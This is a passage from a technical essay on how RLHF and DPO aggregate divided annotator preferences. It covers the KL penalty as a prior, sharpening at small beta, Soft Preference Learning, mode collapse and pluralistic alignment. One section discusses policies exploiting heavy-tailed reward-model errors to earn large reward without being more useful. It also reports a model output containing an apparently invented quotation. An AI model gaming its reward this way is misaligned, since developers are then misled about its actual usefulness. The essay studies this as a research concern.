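| Contested posts: matches the majority | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
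| Contested posts: matches a dissenter | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence in errors on hateful-or-offensive posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods recovers what the majority vote discards, and recommend changing how annotators label posts instead. But they count a prediction as correct only if it matches the majority, so lower accuracy on contested posts isn't necessarily a failure for a method meant to preserve minority views.

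All three models matched the majority about twice as often as they matched a dissenter, which is also the ratio of votes in a 2–1 split. So in this experiment, training on majority labels did not clearly make predictions favour the majority more than the votes did. This is consistent with the calculation for small panels, where people from a minority sometimes outnumber the others. The models differed more in confidence, and the one trained on majority labels was much more confident in its mistakes on posts that had divided annotators.

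The per-annotator model averaged its predictions over all annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues note that this can hide minority views even if the model has learned them. Jury learning instead lets the developer choose how much weight each demographic group gets in the final prediction. The researchers couldn't test it because HateXplain doesn't include its annotators' demographics.

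## What does the KL penalty defer to?

The trained model's responses depend on the reward model's scores and also on how likely the model was to write each response before policy training, which no annotator judged. This second influence comes from the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt, the standard objective is

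Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The account of DPO gave the best policy without proof. Written as an equation, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

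Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof along these lines.)

With two responses, it is easier to work with odds:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

This case uses only the short answer A and the long answer B from the running example. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer A, the score gap is log(55/45), or about 0.2, so training multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by (55/45)^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained policy writes A.

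| How often the reference policy writes A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

In the top row, the trained policy writes B more often than A at both settings, although most annotators prefer A and the reward model scores it higher. The starting policy's tendency to write B outweighs the annotators' preference for A. Raising A from 10% to 50% would require 90% of annotators to prefer it when β = 1, and about 55.5% when β = 0.1. The jump from 50% to 88% is a separate effect of a small β, which the next section explains.

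The reference policy matters most when annotators are closely divided. Staying at the reference incurs no penalty, so the policy moves only if the extra reward offsets the penalty. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this to show that the KL divergence of π* from the reference is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. A close vote produces a small score gap, so moving can gain little reward and π* stays close to the reference.

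A response with zero reference probability can never appear, because zero times any number is zero. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but in practice very rare responses are also hard to reinforce, because RLHF samples responses from the policy during training and can't reward one that is never sampled.

### The reference policy as a prior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis explains the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, shows that the optimal policy π* has this form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. In effect, π* describes what the reference model would probably have written, given that its output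 was good.

On this reading, β controls how much the evidence counts. At β = 1, a 55–45 vote multiplies the odds by 55/45. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 55/45 ten times, as if there were ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update.

The analogy is imperfect. In ordinary Bayesian inference, enough evidence overwhelms the prior, but here a 55–45 split among a million annotators produces the same score gap, and so the same policy, as a 55–45 split among a hundred. The prior is also unusual because it measures how often a model would write each response rather than how likely each response is to be the better one.

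### Whose habits are these?

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers almost always use the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) as the reference, and argues that the field has neglected which model it should be. Lambert adds that the reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The reference's habits therefore come from the people who wrote the pretraining text and those who wrote the example answers. Nobody asked the people who wrote the pretraining text how a chatbot should respond. Those who wrote the example answers knew what the answers were for, but nobody asked them how much weight their habits should have against later preference judgments.

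These habits can persist. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the stances language models acquired in supervised fine-tuning, on topics such as abortion, barely changed during later training on two popular preference datasets. But they also barely changed under SimPO, which has no reference policy, so the KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the datasets contain few comparisons on such topics. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much more robust.

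Pretraining can also influence the scores. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found different value biases in reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open-weight models. The differences remained after controlling for the preference data, and the paper traced them to the probabilities that the original models assigned to text. Some pretraining biases may therefore affect the result twice, through the prior and through the scores that are treated as evidence.

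At the optimum, the odds between two responses are proportional to their odds under the reference policy. This is a narrower result than saying that the penalty makes a model defer to pretraining norms. The reference policy has usually been fine-tuned after pretraining, so pretraining isn't its only source. Its habits also reflect what people often write, which can differ from what they approve of. For example, the web is full of insults, but few of the people who wrote them would recommend that chatbots do the same. Similarly, a 10% probability for A doesn't mean that anyone considers short answers worse.

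"Defer" is a fair description of the developers' choice, though, since they pick the reference and set its weight. This choice passes the working test for a normative commitment. Of two equally fluent and accurate fine-tuned models, one might write A 10% of the time and the other 50%. Given the same votes, using the first as the reference favours the 45 annotators and using the second favours the 55. Developers can't use the reward model's accuracy to decide between them, because its scores are the same in both cases.

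### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the influence of the reference policy an algorithmic bias and point out that it persists even with a perfect reward model. The calculations above already assume a perfect reward model, whose scores reproduce the 55–45 vote exactly, so better preference data would not help. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference policy gives nearly all the probability to one of two responses, and the trained policy does the same almost regardless of what annotators prefer.

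Replacing KL with another measure from the same broad family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove the bias either, but it can change the bias's size. One alternative, forward KL, swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence. If the reference policy writes A 10% of the time, the trained policy writes it 12% of the time at β = 1 under either version. At β = 0.1, it writes A 59% of the time with forward KL, compared with 45% with the usual KL. Xiao and colleagues say that collapse continues under any f-divergence, but forward KL can give some probability to a response that the reference policy would never write, if that response's score is high enough.

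To see whether collapse happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy often gave one response almost all the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect differences in length are partly responsible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

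The finding is less alarming than it looks. Any particular long text is very improbable, but there are vastly more long texts than short ones, so a model can write long answers most of the time even if each is far less likely than some particular short answer. If one text in a pair is much less probable than the other, that doesn't show that the model has stopped producing that kind of answer.

### Matching the reward model's preferences

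Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the policy match the reward model, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)) and A appears exactly 55% of the time. They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R and maximise

Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))].

At the best policy, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must be the same, so r + R(π) + π · R′(π) is constant. If the policy matches the reward model, then r equals log π plus a constant. This gives

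R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants add the same total to the objective for every policy, so only −log π affects which policy is optimal. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied the output is. The result is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability.

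Nearly all possible texts are gibberish, and in practice this method failed to produce natural language. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the standard KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new regulariser only to texts whose reference probability is above a threshold and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They concede that this way of identifying natural text is somewhat arbitrary. The reference policy still determines which responses are acceptable, although it no longer sets the odds between them.

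They measured success by the average KL divergence between the trained model's preferences within pairs and the reward model's, which would be zero for a perfect match. The restricted method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The side effects were large in the Llama experiment, where the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the regulariser is meant to encourage variety. Both models were small even by 2024 standards. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty. Later researchers have tried other ways to reduce the reference policy's influence, some of which are described below.

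Preference matching also has normative commitments. It assigns probability to individual texts, so a kind of answer becomes more likely when it has more versions. If there are three equally good wordings of B and only one of A, the policy writes A 29% of the time instead of 55%. This is another case of the near-duplicates problem, and it may help explain why the responses grew longer. With the fitted scores from the full example, the policy would also write C, the clumsy version of B, about 12% of the time, although all 100 annotators think B is better. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion, but even those prompts have some answers that everyone considers worse.

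### The case for staying close

The gibberish from OPT-1.3B shows why developers want a reference policy. Most of the model's ability to write comes from the reference policy, whereas a reward model is trained only on a limited set of comparisons. According to Lambert, too much optimisation can cause problems such as repeated text, sudden changes of language and fluent mathematical reasoning that reaches badly wrong answers. Lambert also reports research in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked a model's KL divergence from its starting point.

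The penalty can also limit how far a policy exploits errors in the reward model, depending on the kind of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true utility plus an error. If both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and the error is independent of utility, then weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit, provided utility has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it.

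For example, suppose that one text in a million has a mistaken score of 1,000 and all others score about zero. A policy that writes such texts 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. But they doubt that real errors are independent of utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence, which also keeps a model close to its starting behavior.

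Another argument is that developers should be cautious about limited feedback. If a large population were evenly split, a random sample of 100 people would still produce at least 55 votes for A about 18% of the time. Overturning a well-established habit on that basis would be rash. But a fixed β applies the same caution to a million votes as to a hundred. A developer who wants caution to depend on the amount of evidence could instead shrink the score gaps when there are few labels.

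These arguments are mostly about competence. They support staying close to the reference where it is better informed than the reward model, for instance about grammar or facts. They don't explain why B should start out nine times as likely as A when both are fluent and people just differ in taste. The KL penalty works the same way in both cases, because it depends only on probabilities.

### Other defaults

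Removing the reference policy means choosing another default. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe two methods that remove it. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and trains the model until the preferred one leads by a set margin. ORPO combines a comparison term with imitation of the preferred responses, which makes those responses the default.

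*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that, for options of equal length, scoring without a reference is the same as using a reference that gives every option equal probability. In its example, a teacher model chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%. Training a student model only on evenly balanced comparisons between the two pulls it to 50–50. This either corrects a bias or discards useful knowledge, depending on why the teacher preferred one action.

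A policy can also stay near its starting point without a penalty. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, so each update mostly adjusts the probabilities of text it already writes. Training tends to find a policy close to the original among the many that would score well.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, use the reference only when it doesn't contradict the preference label. Standard DPO trains the policy to improve on the reference, so the training signal fades as the policy improves, even if it still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and training has cut that to 2.7 times. At β = 1, the signal is down to 12% of its maximum. Yuan and colleagues treat the reference as neutral for pairs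 where it favours the rejected response, which raises the signal in this example to 73%.

Such conflicts are common. Even a reference model already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs in a public dataset. The new method improved scores on instruction-following tests by an average of 41% relative to DPO. But those tests measure general performance and don't show whose preferences the model satisfies when people disagree.

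Developers can also combine several reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that if the objective includes a weighted KL penalty for each reference, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/β) times a weighted geometric mean of the reference probabilities. A response therefore gets zero probability if any reference assigns it zero. Someone also has to choose the models and their weights, and adding models trained on much the same web text may add few new perspectives.

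The table applies these defaults to the 55–45 vote, starting from a model that writes A 10% of the time. The combined reference gives equal weight to that model and to one that writes A 50% of the time. The last row uses the DPO loss without its reference term.

| Default | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, standard penalty | 12% | 45% |
| Starting model, forward KL | 12% | 59% |
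| Two combined references | 29% | 71% |
| Reference ignored when it contradicts a label | 33% | 74% |
| No reference | 55% | 88% |

The votes are the same in every row. At β = 0.1, the default determines whether the model writes the short or the long answer more often.

### When the default belongs to a vendor

Many organisations use a model that another company has already trained, so they inherit its defaults. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, models how far prompts can move a system's recommendations from its usual ones. The behavioural feasible set contains every distribution of recommendations whose KL divergence from that baseline is below some budget. If a system recommends one of two options 90% of the time, bringing it down to an even split requires a divergence of at least 0.51. This rises to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%.

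Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination levels are legal but rising. In each dilemma, one option was more cautious or considerate. Park then added pressure to choose the other option, such as a threat of bankruptcy. The table shows how often this pressure reversed a model's majority recommendation, counting only dilemmas where the model had first favoured the cautious option.

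| Model | Dilemmas where it leaned towards the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before post-training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after post-training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

In a separate test, Park had only the two versions of Llama rank the interests of five groups affected by a business decision. Post-training reduced how often Llama put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and increased how often it put customers first from 8% to 42%. The overall inequality between the groups hardly changed, so Park concludes that post-training replaced one bias with another.

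The experiment doesn't show that a KL penalty caused the rigidity. Park uses KL divergence to measure behaviour and can't observe how the commercial models' developers trained them. The untrained Llama model was also easy to reverse partly because its initial preference was slight, averaging 58% in the relevant dilemmas. Its reversals may reflect indecision more than openness to good reasons. Some of the rigidity is also desirable, since a company's financial trouble is a poor reason to keep selling contaminated food.

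The comparison also complicates the idea that models defer to pretraining. Post-training changed Llama's recommendations considerably, and a company that adopts the finished model inherits the results of that training along with whatever remains from pretraining. Lambert notes that finished models can be much harder to change, and that starting from a model that has only been pretrained is often better.

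A company that can train the model further can eventually overcome the vendor's default by using the result of each training round as the reference for the next. Suppose the vendor's model writes A 10% of the time and B the rest, and the company's customers prefer A to B by 55 to 45. If the company trains at β = 1, A overtakes B in the eleventh round. A company that can only write prompts can't update the reference this way.

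## Why can a modest majority become near-certainty after training?

A small β weakens the influence of the reference policy, but it also makes the trained policy far more one-sided than the votes. To isolate the second effect, suppose the reference policy produces the short answer A and the long answer B equally often.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of annotators prefers one of two responses, the optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO satisfies

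π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β).

This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, because with two responses the fitted values of exp(r) are proportional to the shares. With a neutral reference, the trained policy's probabilities equal the shares at β = 1. They are proportional to the tenth power of the shares at β = 0.1, and to the hundredth power at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

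| Annotators who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The 80–20 split at β = 0.1 is the paper's own example. With a 55–45 split and β = 0.01, the model writes B about once in 500 million answers.

We can picture the tenth power as drawing ten annotators at random and redrawing all ten until they agree. When they do, there is an 88% chance that they agree on A. At β = 0.01, we would draw a hundred annotators instead of ten.

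The same arithmetic applies to preferences that hardly matter. If annotators are almost indifferent between two synonyms, a model trained with a small β will still use the same one nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues connect this with research showing that some of the words ChatGPT uses often became far more common in academic papers after its release.

These figures hold only if the scores keep their scale from the Bradley–Terry fit. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who rescales rewards before training the policy also changes how one-sided the policy becomes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, normally rescales rewards within each group of sampled responses. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO therefore combines preferences differently from standard RLHF.

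Sharpening does not always help the majority, because it magnifies the lead of whichever response has the highest score. When the pool contains all three responses from the running example, B has the highest score, although 55 of the 100 annotators prefer A. With a neutral reference, B would get 55% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.5% at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to more than two responses only by assuming that a version of the Bradley–Terry model holds.

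### One penalty, two effects

The KL penalty is the sum of two terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y).

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The other sum is the negative of the cross-entropy, and it is higher when the policy produces text that is likely under the reference. With a neutral reference, this sum is the same for every policy, so the sharpening in the table comes entirely from the low weight on entropy.

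*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this identity to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few responses. Its proof shows that every response the reference model can write keeps some probability, but that probability could be as low as one in 500 million, so the output could still be concentrated on a few responses.

Developers lower β so that preferences can override the reference policy's habits. Since β multiplies both terms, this also reduces the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The optimal policy becomes

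π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

Setting α = β gives the standard objective. Setting α = 1 with a neutral reference model reproduces the annotators' shares, whatever β is. If the reference model instead produces A only 10% of the time, Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 produces A 49.5% of the time. This is much closer to the 55% of annotators who want A than the 12% produced by the standard penalty at β = 1.

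The drawback is that the exponent β/α also weakens the reference policy's judgement of what counts as sensible text. If the reference considers a garbled answer a million times less likely than a fluent one with the same score, then at α = 1 and β = 0.1 the trained policy makes it only four times less likely. (Preference matching, which produced gibberish in its unrestricted form, is the case α = 1 and β = 0.)

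In theory, the method is equivalent to applying a temperature of α/β to the DPO policy's distribution over whole responses. Ordinary temperature, which users can change when they sample from a model, flattens the distribution over each token separately, so small risks accumulate. If each token had a 1% chance of being nonsensical, 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one nonsensical token.

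### Testing Soft Preference Learning

The experiments used β = 0.1 and various values of α. The formula shows how far each setting goes towards proportional output, assuming a neutral reference:

| α/β | Output share of a response that 55% prefer | Output share of a response that 80% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard DPO) | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 1.1 | 86% | 99.9997% |
| 2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 62% | 97% |
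| 11 | 55% | 78% |

For the main test, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Their three measures of variety were the distance between embeddings, a language model's ratings of logical disagreement, and its ratings of differences in content. Their three measures of quality were a chatbot benchmark, the scores of a separate reward model, and likelihood under the reference policy. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairings of these measures. On six of the nine, it also beat DPO combined with sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

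Quality still fell as variety rose. The researchers got the best results between the standard setting and the proportional one, and suggest label noise may be part of the reason. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in this dataset. Where disagreement is just error, some sharpening removes it, much as majority voting does.

Even at a moderate setting of α/β = 2, one fluent answer about social class supported its argument with what looks like an invented quotation from the philosopher Frantz Fanon. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 did worse, and its text broke down into fragments of code and non-words.

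A second experiment tested whether variety helps a model solve mathematics problems when it can make many attempts. It used another version of Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
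|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy, 128 attempts | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and the benefit was sensitive to α/β. At α/β = 1.2, success on hard problems with 128 attempts fell to 43.1%, below standard DPO. On the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult test, 1.2 was the best setting, with 31.9% against 28.0% for DPO. Both settings are very close to standard DPO, so these gains are not evidence for proportional output.

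The third test measured calibration. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. On two multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been before preference training. Raising α corrected this and kept accuracy about the same. Values slightly above the standard setting improved both calibration and accuracy.

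None of these tests shows whether a model's answers match the range of opinion in a population. The closest is an experiment with 60 political statements. The model wrote 32 responses to each statement, and another model rated how far each response agreed with it. At α/β = 2, the ratings were more spread out than under standard DPO, but the researchers did not compare the spread with survey data. At that setting, the formula still gives an 80% majority 99.9% of the output.

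### Does the penalty cause the loss of variety?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, find that the penalty preserves variety. They trained a very small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, rewarding any valid route. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and then kept losing variety until it produced only one route for each pair of points. With a penalty, it kept finding many routes but made more errors.

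The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The reward term always favours concentration, because the policy gains about 0.2 each time it writes A instead of B, however often it already writes A. Without a penalty, the best policy would therefore write A every time, even if only 50.1% of annotators preferred it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty's entropy term opposes this concentration, so a penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, but at β = 0.1 or below it is too weak to preserve much. Slocum and colleagues identify a problem with using β for two purposes, since a β large enough to keep the shares proportional would also keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

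### Forward and reverse KL

Other researchers blame the direction of the penalty, which is normally reverse KL. According to a common rule of thumb, reverse KL makes a model pick one kind of answer, while forward KL, which swaps the two distributions being compared, makes it cover all of them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rely on this reasoning in *The Choice of Divergence*. They report that models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their alternative, which uses forward KL or a related measure, improved results on mathematics and database queries for both single and repeated attempts. It also drops the penalty on problems that the starting model hasn't mastered, so the switch from reverse KL may not explain the whole gain. In a smaller comparison on mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found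 that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept more variety than was useful.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rule of thumb doesn't carry over to this kind of training. The rule holds when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model can represent both peaks, so it matters more whether the target itself has two. That depends mainly on the size of the score gaps, the reference policy and β. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by more than 10^43.

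Under their formula for the forward-KL optimum, with a neutral reference and a 55–45 vote, the model gives A 55% of the time at β = 1, 81% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Forward KL therefore also turns a modest majority into a large one, but it leaves the minority answer much more common than reverse KL does. At β = 0.01, the model still writes B about once in 40 answers, compared with once in 500 million under reverse KL.

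### Correct answers and contested values

Much of this research concerns reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0. Equal scores cancel in the formula for the optimal policy, so the odds between two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model at any β. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers. In theory, a small β therefore removes errors and preserves the variety among correct answers.

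In practice, training often loses that variety anyway. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the standard runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The objective can't explain why some runs settled on 2 instead.

According to Dymetman, a model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly but can easily memorise one correct answer. When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy then outweighs any loss of variety. In a toy example with nine correct sequences, a restricted model trained at β = 0.1 put 97% of its probability on one of them.

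d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point to a feedback loop: an answer with a small early lead appears in more samples, earns more reinforcement and so becomes more common still. They built a benchmark of problems with many solutions, such as colouring a network so that no neighbours match. Training reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, coloured the networks correctly in all 1,024 attempts at one level, but two correct answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time.

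Better training can fix this, because the objective does not reward dropping a correct answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally, which improved accuracy and variety. The same remedy would not preserve B in the running example. B has a lower score because fewer people prefer it, so the policy that best meets the objective rarely produces it, and more accurate optimisation would only bring the policy closer to that result.

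Sharpening can help when annotators are judging a fact. If 80% of them choose the right date for a battle, a model that gives that date 99.9999% of the time is better than one that is wrong 20% of the time. But if 55% of them share a misconception, a small β makes the model repeat it almost every time.

### Should output match opinion?

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a model to respond to disagreement. Under distributional pluralism, the model's output is proportional, meaning it gives each answer as often as people in some reference population do. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents a range of defensible views. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a perspective the user specifies.

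Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are split among education, a universal basic income and lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that recommends a higher minimum wage 99% of the time could make a contested view look settled to millions of users. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on output variety, Dhingra (2026) describes such uniformity as harmful where fair representation is the goal, because it can erase minorities.

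When users want one good answer, proportional output gives fewer of them the kind they prefer. Suppose users, like the annotators, split 55–45 between preferring short and long answers, and the model can't tell who is asking. If it always writes short answers, 55% of users get what they prefer. If it writes short answers 55% of the time, only 50.5% do (0.55² + 0.45²). People who prefer long answers get one 45% of the time instead of never, while people who prefer short answers get one 55% of the time instead of always. The choice of entropy weight therefore meets the working test for a normative commitment, since the reward model is equally accurate either way.

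The objection is stronger for questions of fact. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that if 10% of people believed the Earth was flat, a proportional model would confidently say so in about a tenth of its conversations. The paper argues that a model should report how likely a claim is to be true, given the evidence. Similarly, if 1% of annotators preferred a dangerous reply to a refusal, a proportional model would give that reply to 10,000 of every million people who asked. At β = 0.1, the model would almost never give it.

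Someone who asks a contested question once also sees only one answer. A proportional model might recommend lower taxes on the wealthy without mentioning that 90% of survey respondents chose something else. Dhingra distinguishes variety across responses from several views within one response, and notes that current models tend to give several views within one response. This is often the better way to represent a minority on political questions, because every user can then see that people disagree. It doesn't work for response length, since an answer can't be both short and long, so it makes more sense to ask users which they want or remember their preference.

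GX-Chen and colleagues offer an alternative to sharpening and proportionality. They adjust the rewards so that the optimal policy gives every response scoring above a chosen threshold the same probability. In a test on open-ended questions, this increased the number of distinct answers from 3.9 to 4.6 and also improved quality, as measured by a reward model not used in training. Applied to annotators' preferences, the method would give two responses above the threshold equal shares whether the vote was 55–45 or 90–10, so which minorities the model represents would depend on the threshold.

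The appropriate amount of variety also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, while a request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many. Mathematical solutions can differ in method but not in result, and advice can differ in viewpoint. The paper's system classifies a prompt, then asks the model for the kind of variety that suits it. A single α or β for all prompts can't capture these distinctions.

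Someone still has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and the survey on inequality shows how hard that can be. How much weight to give equality is a question of values, but which policy would reduce inequality most is partly factual, so the 55% who chose the minimum wage could be wrong.

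## What do the proposed replacements commit to instead?

Soft Preference Learning and clone-robust losses adjust parts of the standard pipeline. Other proposals replace the single score, the objective or the single policy, but each still has to settle the conflict between the 55 annotators who want the short answer A and the 45 who want the long answer B. Some depend on utilities as well as votes, so this section reuses the two profiles that fit the same votes. In Profile I, the 55 value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the 45 value them at 0, 1 and 0.9. In Profile II, the 55 value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 45 value them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

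### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Because the preference model handles each pair directly, it can represent a majority cycle, and it depends much less than a reward model on which responses developers chose to compare.

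Training then becomes a game in which two players each choose a policy, each policy writes a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers that player's response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In one version of the algorithm, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model, and its reward is the predicted preference.

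For a single prompt and without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the running example, A beats both other responses, so the policy always writes A, as the 55% majority prefers, and people who want a long answer never get one. But adding clumsy versions of B to the pool no longer helps B. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, although near-copies can, however close they are.

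When majorities form a cycle, the policy has to randomise. Suppose response X beats Y by a margin of k, Y beats Z by m, and Z beats X by n (a 60–40 vote is a margin of 0.2). Let x, y and z be the probabilities with which the policy produces each response. The policy must break even against every response, or an opponent could exploit it. Breaking even against X requires n · z = k · y, and against Y it requires k · x = m · z. So x, y and z are in the proportion m : n : k, which means each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

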